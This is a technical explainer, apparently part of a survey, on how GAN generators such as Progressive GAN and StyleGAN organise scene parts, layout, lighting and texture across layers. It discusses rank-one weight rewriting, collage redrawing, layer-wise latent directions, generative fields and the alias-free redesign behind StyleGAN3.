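The Fréchet inception distance rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. An older method, which pastes internal values from one face into the same place in another, also scored 5.4, although its composites had visibly misaligned noses, so the small increases for BEGAN hybrids are weak evidence that the parts fit. *Exploiting Spatial Dimensions of Latent in GAN for Real-time Image Editing* (2021) reports a stricter test, in which a classifier for fake images reached an average precision above 98% on composites made with Collins and colleagues' method.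 However, the classifier may have recognised traces that all StyleGAN pictures share rather than the joins.

Single channels may be too small for this kind of transplant. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021) group StyleGAN2's channels by where they are active, on the grounds that changing a single channel does not normally produce anything meaningful. That claim seems too strong, since Wu and colleagues found single channels with local effects, though these were a small minority in their bedroom generator.

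### A layer as a memory

A transplant changes one picture, but in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) change the generator's weights so that every later picture follows a new rule, such as drawing a tree in place of a dome.

They treat a convolutional layer as a memory that links keys to values. The key k is the list of 512 numbers that the layer receives at one position. In their example, the layer has 256 units with 3×3 filters, so each key contributes 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers, the value v, to the surrounding patch. The weights form a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and v = Wk. This is ordinary convolution written in another form, which is useful because similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys.

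Suppose that training has chosen the weights W<sub>0</sub> to store many pairs of keys and values with as little squared error as possible. To link a key k<sub>*</sub> to a new value v<sub>*</sub>, one looks for

$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \sum_i \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_1 k_* = v_*$$

The solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda d^{\top}, \qquad d = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}$$

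The change is a rank-one update because each of its rows is a multiple of the same list d. At any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number d·k.

The factor C<sup>−1</sup> limits the change to common keys. Suppose keys have two features, "roof" and "round". The memory holds 100 keys with only the first, (1, 0), and one key with only the second, (0, 1). The new key for a dome is (1, 1). If d were simply k<sub>*</sub>, an ordinary roof would receive half of the dome's change. C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so d is (0.01, 1), and an ordinary roof receives about 1%, but the single "round" key receives almost as much change as the dome.

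Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues keep the same d and find Λ by gradient descent. In the example, this leaves 2,304 numbers to adjust instead of the 1,179,648 in W.

### Hats for horses and trees for domes

In one edit, a user selects a rider's helmet in a generated picture and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The program copies the helmet's internal values, not its pixels, and uses them as the target v<sub>*</sub>. The user marks a few more horse heads to show where the rule should apply, and the program combines their keys into one direction d. After the update, the generator draws hats on horses in many poses and sizes. According to Bau and colleagues, the training photographs contain no hats on horses, and the original generator drew none.

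They measured two other edits, each on 10,000 generated church images. They used the segmenter to count how many dome pixels changed to the intended class, and LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, to measure the change outside the domes. An LPIPS score of 0 means no change.

| Method | Domes to spires: pixels changed | Change elsewhere | Domes to trees: pixels changed | Change elsewhere |
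|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained update | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |
| Matching places and pasting pixels | 70.0% | 0.08 | 46.4% | 0.09 |

The small changes elsewhere in the image are the best evidence here that parts are separable. An update confined to a few directions changes the domes and leaves most of the church alone, while an unrestricted change to the same layer does not leave the rest as intact. The edit reduced realism somewhat, since people judged the unmodified church more realistic than the version with spires in 63.8% of comparisons.

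The 92% and 49% success rates do not establish that a familiar part is easier to insert than a strange one, because the spire edit used ten directions and the tree edit only one. The spire edit also counts as a success if the segmenter relabels a dome as "building", which could happen even if the spire is badly drawn.

The same method can also remove features such as watermarks. Of 1,000 images from the unmodified church generator, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom, like those on stock photographs. Zeroing the 30 units that best matched the text left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 left 4 but began to distort the buildings. A rank-one update removed all the watermarks and changed little else. Its target was an image in which zeroing the 30 units had already removed the text, so the update generalised better than the ablation used to make its example. Watermarks,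 at least, seem to be better described by a direction in the generator's feature space than by a set of units.

Changing one part of a scene can also change a distant part. In a kitchen generator, adding a window also adds a reflection on a shiny table. Bau and colleagues found a rank-one change to layer 6 that reverses this effect, so adding a window makes the table darker. Under a strict measure of independence, the original reflection would be a fault, although a generator that composes scenes well should draw it.

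### What a successful edit can prove

When the generator is edited to put trees on towers, the frozen layers after the edited one still render the tree, and its target values come from a tree the generator had already made. The optimisation links the top of a tower to those values. Bau and colleagues also found that later layers usually render the same object when they receive only its patch of values, with everything around it set to zero. This holds from layer 4 on in Progressive GAN and for layers 6 to 11 in StyleGAN2, so an object's values are fairly self-contained in those layers.

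A successful edit is weaker evidence that the *original* generator had a rule of this kind. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) asked users to warp generated pictures, such as by dragging a cat's ears into curls, and then adjusted the weights until the generator reproduced the warps. Five to ten examples were enough. When the researchers left the weights unchanged and searched for a latent code that would reproduce a strongly warped face, they got only larger eyes. Adjusting the weights had therefore added something that the original generator could not produce. The researchers also added together the weight changes from two edited generators and got cats with both new shapes, which suggests that at least some edits interfere little with each other.

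A successful edit also doesn't show where a rule was stored. Researchers have applied this kind of memory update to language models in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) rewrote 652 facts in a language model and compared the results with a separate test of which layers carry each fact. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and knowing where the test had located the fact raised this to only 94.8%. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for GANs. Until someone does, being able to reverse the reflections by editing layer 6 is poor evidence that the generator computes them there.

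### Turning collages into pictures

In *Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs*, Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021) cut parts out of several pictures, layer them into a collage and use a generator to produce the closest coherent scene. They do not change the generator's weights or middle layers.

This needs an encoder, a second network that predicts a latent code from a picture. To train it, Chai and colleagues generate a picture x = G(z), hide irregular patches of it, and give the encoder E the remaining pixels together with a mask m that shows which pixels are known. The generator redraws the picture from the predicted code. Training reduces

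$$\lVert x - G(E(x_m, m)) \rVert^2 + L_{\text{perceptual}} + L_{\text{latent}}$$

where x<sub>m</sub> is the picture with its hidden patches. The second term compares the two pictures by learned visual features, and the third compares the predicted code with the original one. Because the loss covers the hidden patches too, the encoder must learn which codes fit an incomplete picture. It never trains on a collage or a real photograph.

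For a church collage, a segmenter cuts out a sky, a building, a tree and a foreground from random pictures. The pieces overlap badly and leave holes. The encoder receives the mask of known pixels but no information about where each piece came from. The redrawn pictures have no seams, and parts move or change colour to fit. In one collage the lower half of a tower was missing, and the redrawn tower reached the ground. For living rooms drawn by Progressive GAN, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 72.8 for the raw collages to 14.9 after redrawing, compared with 13.2 for the generator's ordinary pictures.

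The redrawing can also change parts of the image the user wanted to keep. When Chai and colleagues pasted in a rectangle containing a tree and a piece of another church, the main building changed.

### Is the encoder doing the work?

Chai and colleagues compared several ways to find a code for each of the same 200 collages of real church photographs. Error is the average difference from the known pixels. Density measures how close the results are to real photographs, and higher is better.

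| Generator and method | Error | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, search for the code | 0.23 | 1.04 |
| Progressive GAN, encoder | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Progressive GAN, encoder, then search | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| StyleGAN2, search for the code | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| StyleGAN2, encoder | 0.36 | 1.86 |
| StyleGAN2, encoder, then search | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| CycleGAN, trained to turn collages into photographs | 0.14 | 0.43 |

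Progressive GAN does not need the encoder to produce realistic images. Optimizing only to match the collage gives lower error and higher density than using the encoder, so the generator itself must be keeping the results close to plausible churches.

With StyleGAN2, by contrast, density drops from 1.86 to 0.38 when the search starts from the encoder's output and improves the match. The generator can evidently produce implausible mixtures, but the encoder avoids the codes that produce them. This may be because the StyleGAN2 encoder predicts a separate w for each layer, which allows combinations that never occur in normal use. Chai and colleagues conclude that the latent code already represents parts compositionally. That is reasonable for Progressive GAN, but much of the correction in StyleGAN2 could come from the encoder.

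### Measuring independence between parts

To measure how far a change spreads, Chai and colleagues replace one part of a generated face, such as the hair, with the same region from 20 other faces, and redraw each collage. They calculate how much each pixel varies across the 20 results and average this over the pixels outside the replaced part. They repeat this 100 times. A score of 0 would mean nothing else changed.

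| Part replaced | Progressive GAN | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.167 | 0.148 |
| Skin | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| Hair | 0.170 | 0.140 |
| Nose | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| Mouth | 0.038 | 0.045 |

Skin has the highest score in both generators, perhaps because it carries the lighting of the whole face, as Chai and colleagues suggest for StyleGAN2. The low scores for noses and mouths are harder to interpret. If the encoder ignored a new mouth, nothing outside the mouth would change either, and the score would be perfect. Collins and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the change outside a part with the change inside it.

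Some parts of a generated image depend on each other because they do in real objects. When Chai and colleagues changed the colour of a car's rear door, the whole body changed colour, while replacing a tyre had a very local effect. Most cars have matching doors, whatever tyres they have, so a generator that treated each door as a separate part would draw worse cars.

### Composition or the nearest familiar picture

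A redrawn collage could look coherent because the generator has combined the parts, or because the encoder has found a familiar church that roughly resembles them. The density scores give some support to the second explanation. For StyleGAN2 churches, density is 0.88 for ordinary generated pictures and 1.50 for redrawn collages, so the redrawn collages are closer to typical photographs than the generator's random pictures are. Passing ordinary generated pictures through the encoder raises their density to 1.06, so the encoder causes part of the increase even without a collage.

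Coverage, the share of real photographs with a generated picture nearby, should fall if collages all produce a few typical pictures. For churches, it stays at 0.87 whether the encoder receives ordinary pictures or collages. For StyleGAN2 faces, it falls from 0.89 with ordinary pictures to 0.74 with collages, so some variety is lost when the parts of a face come from different people.

The replacement experiments count against the simplest version of the objection, that the encoder returns the nearest whole face. If it did, new hair would often bring a new nose and mouth with it. Chai and colleagues also pasted white windows into living rooms and compared the redrawn collage with a plain average of the two latent codes. Over 500 random pairs, the redrawn collage stayed closer than the average to both the original room and the pasted part. So the system keeps some information about each part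 separately, though it may keep only rough colour and position and fill in typical detail.

As a baseline, researchers could search a large set of the generator's random pictures for the one closest to the collage. If it matched the collage as well as the redrawn version did, there would be little reason to think the generator had composed the parts. Researchers could also ask people to pick the source of each part from several similar candidates. If people could recognise both the original tower and the original tree in the same redrawn picture, rough colour and position would not explain their success. Collages of parts that rarely occur together would make the test harder, but a failure could also mean that the frozen generator has no code for such a scene.

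## Changing the latent code layer by layer

StyleGAN feeds its latent code into every layer, so researchers can change the code at some layers and keep it the same at others. If the early layers determine a room's layout and later layers determine its furniture, changing the code in the early layers should move the walls or the camera, while changing it in later layers should replace the furniture in the same room. Researchers use these experiments to look for variables that describe a whole scene, whereas ablations and transplants mostly target one kind of object.

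### Mixing the codes of two pictures

The simplest experiment is style mixing. Karras and colleagues took two random vectors, computed a w for each, and used one w in some layers and the other in the rest. They divided the 18 layers of a 1024×1024 face generator into coarse layers (4×4 and 8×8 grids), middle layers (16×16 and 32×32) and fine layers (64×64 and above).

Karras and colleagues judged by eye what the coarse, middle and fine styles control. When the coarse styles come from portrait B and the rest from portrait A, the new face has B's pose, face shape, glasses and general hairstyle, but A's colours and lighting. If only the middle styles come from B, the face takes on B's smaller features, including whether the eyes are open. B's fine styles mainly bring its colour scheme and finest texture. In the bedroom generator, coarse styles mostly control the camera's viewpoint, middle styles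 select the furniture, and fine styles affect colours and small details of materials.

The training method encourages this separation. Karras and colleagues generated 90% of the images during training from two codes, switching between them at a random layer. Without this mixing in training, the Fréchet inception distance for faces rises from 4.42 with one code to 8.22 with two and 17.41 with four. With mixing, it rises from 4.40 with one code to 5.11 with two and 9.03 with four.

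When training mixes two latent codes, a property that depended on both coarse and fine layers would often get conflicting inputs, and the discriminator could detect the resulting faults. Training therefore favours a generator that controls each property within a few neighbouring layers. Karras and colleagues suspect that mixing makes it harder for w to encode properties that span several scales. Some of the specialization among StyleGAN's layers may come from training with mixed codes, and the layers of a GAN trained without mixing might be less specialized.

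### A direction for each concept

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, used measurements instead of judging by eye. Their main generator was a 14-layer StyleGAN that generates 256×256 images. They trained it on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms together, with 500,000 photographs of each.

The researchers generated 500,000 pictures, kept the latent codes, and scored every picture with existing networks. A layout estimator located the line where two walls meet, and they measured layout by the line's position relative to the middle of the picture. A scene classifier with 365 categories gave the probability that the room was, for example, a bedroom. Another classifier scored 102 attributes such as "wood" and "indoor lighting", and a histogram of hues described the colour scheme.

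For each concept, Yang and colleagues took the 2,000 pictures with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest. They fitted a linear support vector machine to find a flat boundary in the latent space with the high-scoring codes on one side and the low-scoring codes on the other. The direction for concept i is n<sub>i</sub>, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary.

The last step, re-scoring, checks whether moving along the direction changes the picture as expected. Yang and colleagues drew K = 1,000 codes, moved each a distance of λ = 2 along n<sub>i</sub>, and ran the classifier again:

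$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(F_i(G(z_k + \lambda n_i)) - F_i(G(z_k)),\; 0\big)$$

Here G is the generator and F<sub>i</sub> is the classifier's score for concept i. To test single layers of StyleGAN, they replaced z in this formula with the style that a layer computes from w, and left the other layers' styles unchanged.

### A railroad in the bedroom

Re-scoring was necessary because a boundary can separate the samples well even when the generator cannot vary the concept. In the bedroom generator, the boundaries for nearly all attributes were about equally accurate. Even the least accurate one, for "railroad", classified 72.3% of samples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

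Bedrooms do not contain railroads, but the classifier still gives every bedroom some score for "railroad". The pictures at the two ends of the ranking must differ in something, perhaps how many long parallel lines they contain. If the latent code determines that feature, the support vector machine can find a boundary for it. Chance can also raise the boundary's measured accuracy. A linear boundary with 512 adjustable weights can classify roughly 65% of 4,000 randomly labelled samples correctly when tested on the samples used to fit it.

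Ranking attributes by how often they occur did not work either. The top three for bedrooms were "no horizon", "man-made" and "enclosed area", which are true of almost every bedroom, so they hardly vary. Re-scoring identified "wood", "indoor lighting" and the less common "cluttered space". In generators trained on other scenes, it identified "boating" for bridges and "eating" for kitchens.

The formula counts increases but replaces decreases with zero, so a concept with an erratic classifier can get a positive Δs from a direction that has no consistent effect. If a step raises the classifier's score by 0.1 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the average change is zero but Δs is 0.05. Steps of the same length in random directions would give a baseline to subtract.

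### Layout, objects, attributes and colour

Changing the latent code affected layout most at layers 0–1 (counting from 0), objects at layers 2–5, attributes at layers 6–11 and colour scheme at layers 12–13.

To check the result, Yang and colleagues then generated 500 pictures, changed several concepts at different layers, and asked 20 people to choose the most suitable layers for each concept.

| Layers chosen | For layout | For objects | For attributes | For colour scheme |
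|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 95% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2–5 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 6–11 | 0% | 0% | 85% | 25% |
| 12–13 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 75% |

People largely agreed with the classifiers, so the pattern is unlikely to come only from classifier errors. But with 20 people, 5% is a single vote. The table also compares four predefined groups of layers, so it doesn't show that the objects belong to layers 2–5 rather than, for example, 3–6.

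Two further comparisons support the separation. When Yang and colleagues changed "indoor lighting" at all layers, the objects in the room changed too, but when they changed it only in layers 6–11, the objects stayed the same. They also moved the styles of layers 0–1 along the directions for layout, objects, lighting and colour in turn. Each time, only the layout changed, so these two layers seem to control little besides viewpoint.

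A step of the same length can be a larger change in one layer than in another, which makes layers harder to compare. But if layers 0–1 were just more sensitive, all four kinds of property would peak there, and they don't. The differences in where the properties peak are therefore more reliable than the height of any one peak.

### From sofa to bed

To find out what changes when a living room becomes a bedroom, Yang and colleagues moved the codes of 500 generated living rooms across the boundary towards "bedroom", and then from "bedroom" towards "dining room". They ran Xiao and colleagues' segmenter before and after each change and compared the labels pixel by pixel.

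Most ceiling and floor pixels kept their labels. Sofas in the living rooms turned into beds and pillows, and the beds then turned into dining tables and chairs. Some objects that suit several kinds of room remained, such as a lamp that stayed in the same place when the living room became a bedroom.

This resembles what happened when researchers switched off window units and the generator produced doors, mirrors or paintings instead. The generator seems to determine where a large object goes separately from whether it is a sofa or a bed. This is a form of composition, since the same room can hold different furniture.

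But the direction changes all the furniture at once. It controls the type of room, and the experiment does not test whether the generator could replace the bed and keep the bedside table. Pixel counts also cannot distinguish between one sofa becoming one bed of similar outline and the generator drawing a new arrangement over the same area.

### What "layout" and "objects" stand for

The terms "layout" and "objects" are broader than what was measured. "Layout" meant the horizontal position of one corner of the room, so a deeper room, a lower ceiling or a different arrangement of chairs would get the same score if the corner stayed in place. The layout estimator works only indoors, and Yang and colleagues report that they could not change the layout of a church. "Objects" meant the scene classifier's judgement of the type of room, though the sofas and beds show that the furniture changes with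 the room type.

The evidence for the full order also comes from only one kind of generator. Progressive GAN receives its latent code only at the first layer, so there is no separate code to change at layer 6. Re-scoring can still find directions in its z but cannot assign them to layers. The closest comparison is with dissection, which found most object units in the middle layers and mostly materials, edges and colours in later layers.

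BigGAN receives parts of its code at every resolution, but its class label already fixes the type of scene. Yang and colleagues split its 12 layers into two halves and tested only attributes. Changing the upper half worked better than changing the lower half or all the layers. This matches the StyleGAN finding that upper layers control attributes, but the experiment did not test the order in which layers determine layout and objects.

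### How much the architecture decides in advance

The 14-layer StyleGAN has two layers at each resolution, so the four groups also work on grids of different sizes.

| Property | Layers | Grids |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0–1 | 4×4 |
| Objects | 2–5 | 8×8 and 16×16 |
| Attributes | 6–11 | 32×32, 64×64 and 128×128 |
| Colour scheme | 12–13 | 256×256 |

An early feature map with sixteen cells is too coarse to outline a lamp, but it can put a wall further to the left. The last layers have at most a couple of convolutions left, and each moves information by only one pixel, so they can recolour a wall but cannot move it. In any generator built this way, the layout would have to be fixed well before the last layers, whatever the generator had learned about rooms.

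Sixteen cells are enough to make a picture reddish, so the early layers could set colour despite their small grid. But StyleGAN subtracts the mean of every feature map after each convolution. A uniform tint shifts the mean, so this step would remove most of it before the next layer, while leaving differences between left and right. The design therefore favours setting layout in the early layers and colour in the later ones.

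Early layers can still affect appearance. *3D-aware Image Generation and Editing with Multi-modal Conditions* (2024) examined EG3D, a 3D image generator that closely resembles StyleGAN. An earlier system had used the first seven layers for shape and the last seven for appearance. The 2024 paper found that the first seven also produce some coarse appearance features, and that the last few only refine the texture.

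The division between objects and attributes is harder to explain by the grid's resolution. A 32×32 map is fine enough to outline a bed, so layers 6–7 could in principle determine whether an object is a bed or a sofa. But nobody in the user study chose layers 6–11 for changing objects. The generator probably learned this division, though mixing during training may have sharpened it.

StyleGAN3, a later version, offers a partial test because it starts from smooth wave patterns instead of a 4×4 grid of learned values. Its designers wanted to stop textures from sticking to fixed pixel positions. It has 16 layers whatever the image size. In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) kept the codes of the first two layers fixed and drew random codes for the other 14. All the resulting faces had the same head pose. Changing only the second layer's code rotated the face, but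 also altered its shape and the eyes.

The earliest layers therefore still control pose even without the 4×4 starting grid. But StyleGAN3's design also makes this likely. The first code directly sets how far to shift and rotate the wave patterns, and the later layers are designed to preserve those movements. This explains why the early layers control whether a face is tilted or off-centre. It explains less fully why they control whether a head is turned to one side, since turning the head shows different parts of the face.

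### Generative fields

He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025), in *Generative Fields*, propose a measure for the limits that architecture sets. A generative field is the width of the area in the final picture that one cell of a layer's input can affect. For layer m of N, it is

$$g_m = 1 + \sum_{j=m}^{N} (k_j - 1)\prod_{i=j}^{N} s_i$$

where k<sub>j</sub> is the width of the filter in layer j, and s<sub>i</sub> is 2 if layer i doubles the grid and 1 if it does not. All the filters here are three cells wide. The last layer of a 256×256 StyleGAN2 therefore has a field of 1 + 2 = 3 pixels. The layer before it doubles the grid and adds 2 × 2 = 4, which gives 7, and the next one down has a field of 11.

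The fields grow quickly as the grids get coarser. They are 11 to 91 pixels wide on the grids where Yang and colleagues found attributes, and 123 to 379 pixels wide on those where they found objects. On the 4×4 grid, the field is just over 500 pixels wide, about twice the width of the picture.

He and colleagues predict that a layer can control only features smaller than its field. They tested this with a system that transfers head pose and facial expression from one face to another by adjusting StyleGAN2's styles. The faces in their pictures are about 142 pixels wide. They allowed adjustments only in some layers and averaged the errors over 100 transfers.

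| Layers adjusted | Fields, in pixels | Error in expression | Error in pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 43–506 | 0.016 | 0.99 |
| 0–4 | 123–506 | 0.019 | 1.04 |
| 0–2 | 251–506 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| 3–6 | 59–187 | 0.017 | 1.21 |
| 6–11 | 7–59 | 0.033 | 0.84 |

Layers 0–2 gave the best pose but a poor expression, much as expected if coarse layers control large structures and later ones control the mouth. Layers 6–11, in the last row, have fields far smaller than a face, so they should be worst at turning a head, but their pose error is the second lowest.

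He and colleagues explain that these pictures were badly torn, and that the system had forced the face into a shape that scored well on the pose detector. The torn faces make this credible, but if a broken picture can get a good pose score, the other pose scores are less trustworthy too. The expression figures are more consistent, because all three settings that include layers 3 and 4 did clearly better than the two that leave them out.

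The field also describes only one cell, while a style strengthens or weakens a whole feature map, so even a style in the last layer can change every pixel of the picture. Field size limits how large a structure a single cell can help arrange, which is why a late style can darken an entire room but cannot rotate it. Field size is of little use in predicting whether a layer with a large field will control walls, furniture or lighting, since all of these fit inside the field.

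### Where the lighting is

Yang and colleagues got all their labels from classifiers. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) instead rendered their own training pictures, so they knew each picture's properties without a classifier. The 10,080 pictures show every combination of 20 shapes, four illuminations, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three artistic styles (charcoal, ink pen and oil painting) once. The researchers trained a StyleGAN2 on the pictures without the labels, and then trained an encoder to predict a separate code for each of the generator's 16 layers.

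To find out which layers carry which property, they calculated

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{perm}}\big[I(X;Y_{\text{perm}} \mid Z)\big]$$

Here X is the code at one layer, Y is the property of interest, such as gloss, and Z is all the other properties. The first term measures how much information the code gives about Y when Z is already known. The second is the average result after shuffling the labels, so subtracting it removes the part due to chance.

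Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues found shape and illumination in layers 0–5, gloss in layer 6, artistic style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9–15. A linear model that used only layer 6 ranked pictures by gloss almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. When they scrambled one layer at a time in a model that predicted gloss from all the layers, scrambling layer 6 made the predictions worse than scrambling any other layer.

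The measurements show where the encoder puts information. Because the encoder computes different layers' codes from feature maps of different resolutions, it could contribute to the order in which properties appear across the layers. But when Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues changed the codes and generated new pictures, changes to early layers affected shape and illumination, changes to middle layers affected gloss and style, and changes to late layers affected colour. The generator's behaviour therefore agrees with the measurements.

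Most of this matches the order that Yang and colleagues found, with shape early and colour last, but illumination seems to be an exception. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues place it in the first six layers, on grids up to about 16×16, while Yang and colleagues place "indoor lighting" among the attributes, on grids of 32×32 and above.

The two studies probably mean different things by lighting. In the rendered pictures, one of the four illuminations is "illuminated from the right". Moving a lamp from left to right rearranges large areas of the picture because it changes which side of an object is bright and where its shadow falls. In the other study, "indoor lighting" is a classifier's judgement that a room looks lit by lamps, which can depend on brightness and a warm tint while everything stays in place.

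*Unsupervised learning reveals interpretable latent representations for translucency perception* (Liao, Sawayama and Xiao, 2023) supports this explanation because it found both kinds of lighting in one network, a StyleGAN2 trained on 8,085 photographs of soaps. Layers 4–6 of the network's 18 layers (counting from 1) changed the direction of the light and turned the shadow around the soap. They work on 8×8 and 16×16 grids, like the layers that changed illumination in the rendered pictures. Layers 7–9 changed the lighting environment, such as the strength of the light from behind. They work on 32×32 and 64×64 grids, where Yang and colleagues found indoor lighting.

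Liao and colleagues identified the two kinds of lighting from example sequences, so the match is suggestive but was not measured. Their test with observers covered broader groups of layers. The observers watched a picture change and named the most prominent change, whereas Yang and colleagues had started with a given concept and asked which layers to choose for it.

People chose shape or orientation in about 97% of answers for layers 1–6, and colour in about 73% for layers 10–18. For layers 7–9, they chose material about 75% of the time when one soap was opaque and the other translucent, but only about 35% of the time when the two soaps were similar, often choosing lighting or colour instead. A middle layer can evidently affect several properties, and which one people notice depends on how the two pictures differ.

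Researchers could test this explanation for rooms by repeating Yang and colleagues' method with two lighting scores, one for the side the light comes from and one for overall brightness. If the explanation is right, the score for the light's side should peak in earlier layers than the score for brightness.

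## Where position and texture come from

The late layers of a StyleGAN can change the fabric of a bedspread without moving the bed. A single image can't show whether the new pattern is attached to the bed or fixed to the part of the pixel grid that the bed covers. Researchers test this by changing the latent code smoothly so that the object moves, and checking whether its fine detail moves with it or stays in place.

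In StyleGAN2, much of the detail stays on the same pixels when an object moves. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, call this "texture sticking". To demonstrate it, they averaged pictures of an animal made from codes close to one central code. StyleGAN2's average contained sharp hairs, because the hairs lay on the same pixels in picture after picture. If the fur had moved with the animal, small differences in pose would have blurred the average evenly. They also moved gradually from one code to another, cut the same short vertical strip of pixels from every frame and placed the strips side by side. The result was mostly horizontal streaks, rather than the wavering lines that moving hairs would leave.

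As with hair, brushstrokes and cracks in the paint of generated paintings stayed at the same pixels while the sitter moved. In beach pictures, StyleGAN2 tended to fade details in from a nearly fixed viewpoint. Karras and colleagues conclude that coarse features mainly control whether finer ones are present, and have little control over exactly where those appear.

GAN training does little to prevent this, because the discriminator scores still pictures and stuck hair can look natural in every frame. A discriminator can also score texture without reference to objects. *TRIG* (2026) uses one trained on pictures of textures to score how real a texture looks. Those pictures contain little else, so this discriminator mostly learns local statistics.

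A related fault affects Progressive GAN, the network in which Bau and colleagues found their table and door units. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) observed that teeth and eyes could stay in place as a face turned, then jump to another preferred position. They attributed this to progressive growing, in which each resolution serves for a while as the final one. Its layers therefore learn to produce the sharpest detail their grid allows, and they keep too much of it when finer layers are added. StyleGAN2 abandoned progressive growing, but the hair in its images still stuck in place.

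### Noise attached to pixels

One possible cause is the random noise that StyleGAN adds at every layer. Many details in a portrait, such as stray hairs and pores, don't need exact placement. A generator without noise inputs has to produce their irregular arrangement from its latent code, which uses up capacity and often leaves repeating patterns. In the original StyleGAN, Karras and colleagues therefore gave each layer a fresh grid of random numbers, which is scaled by a learned amount for each feature map and added to it. This lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 4.88 to 4.42 on their main set of faces but made almost no difference on a second set.

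They then generated images from the same latent code with 100 different sets of noise. Hair, outlines and parts of the background varied, while pose and identity stayed the same. Without noise, the images looked flat and painterly. Noise in the coarse layers produced large curls, and noise in the fine layers produced small curls and pores.

This neatly separates incidental detail from content, but each random number is tied to a pixel rather than to a part of the head. If the head turns while the noise stays the same, hairs that depend on the noise may stay where they were.

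### How the grid gets into the picture

Besides noise, another source of fixed positions is aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for a grid turns into a coarser, false one. Suppose a wave completes three cycles every four pixels. Sampled once per pixel, it gives the same values as a wave that completes one cycle every four pixels. If the fine wave moves a tenth of a pixel to the right, the false wave moves three tenths of a pixel to the left. Detail built from such false patterns cannot follow the object properly.

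Karras and colleagues found two operations that cause aliasing in StyleGAN2. One is upsampling, which doubles the grid's height and width. If each value becomes a 2×2 block of copies, the edges of the blocks show which pixels are in even positions and which are in odd ones. This happens at every doubling, so later layers can combine these clues into something like the digits of a coordinate. Smoother upsampling makes the clues fainter, but training can amplify even faint ones.

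The other operation is the nonlinear step after each convolution, which shrinks negative values. This creates a sharp corner wherever a smooth wave crosses zero. A sharp corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies, and those too high for the grid to represent appear as false lower frequencies.

### Rebuilding the layers

To remove these effects, Karras and colleagues treat each feature map as a continuous surface, of which the grid of numbers is only a record. A layer f is equivariant to a shift t if

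$$t \circ f = f \circ t$$

"Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks" redesigns StyleGAN2's layers so that shifting a layer's input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting its output. Convolution already has this property, except at the borders. Upsampling has it if the filter that interpolates between grid points is good enough, so the paper replaces StyleGAN2's filter with one that uses six input pixels in each direction. For the nonlinear step, it temporarily doubles the grid's resolution, applies the step, filters out frequencies too fine for the original grid, and returns to that grid.

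These generators also start from sine waves instead of a learned 4×4 grid, and they keep a ten-pixel margin around the image at every layer so that the borders don't provide information about position. Most layers now carry only patterns much coarser than the finest their grid could represent, which leaves room for the filters to remove finer ones.

To measure the result, they shift the starting waves, generate a picture, and compare it with the original picture shifted by the same amount:

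$$\text{EQ-T} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{2^2}{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(G(t[z_0];w) - t[G(z_0;w)]\big)^2\Big]}$$

Here z<sub>0</sub> is the pattern of starting waves, w is the latent code and t is the shift. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so 2 is their full range. The average covers 50,000 random pairs of a code and a shift, with shifts of up to an eighth of the picture's width in each direction. The score is in decibels, and each additional 20 decibels makes the typical error ten times smaller. EQ-R is the same measure for rotations. Karras and colleagues judge from videos that results look good above about 50 decibels for shifts and around 40 decibels for rotations.

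The table lists the changes in order, with results for faces at 256×256 pixels. Each row includes the changes above it. The unmodified StyleGAN2 has no equivariance score because its learned 4×4 grid cannot be shifted exactly.

| Change | FID | EQ-T | EQ-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 5.14 | – | – |
| Start from waves | 4.79 | 16.23 | 10.81 |
| Remove the noise inputs | 4.54 | 15.81 | 10.84 |
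| Simplify the generator | 5.21 | 19.47 | 10.41 |
| Add margins and better upsampling | 6.02 | 24.62 | 10.97 |
| Filter the nonlinear steps | 6.35 | 30.60 | 10.81 |
| Keep patterns well below the grid's limit | 4.78 | 43.90 | 10.84 |
| Let the latent code shift and rotate the waves | 4.64 | 45.20 | 10.61 |
| Tune the filters for each layer (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 63.01 | 13.12 |
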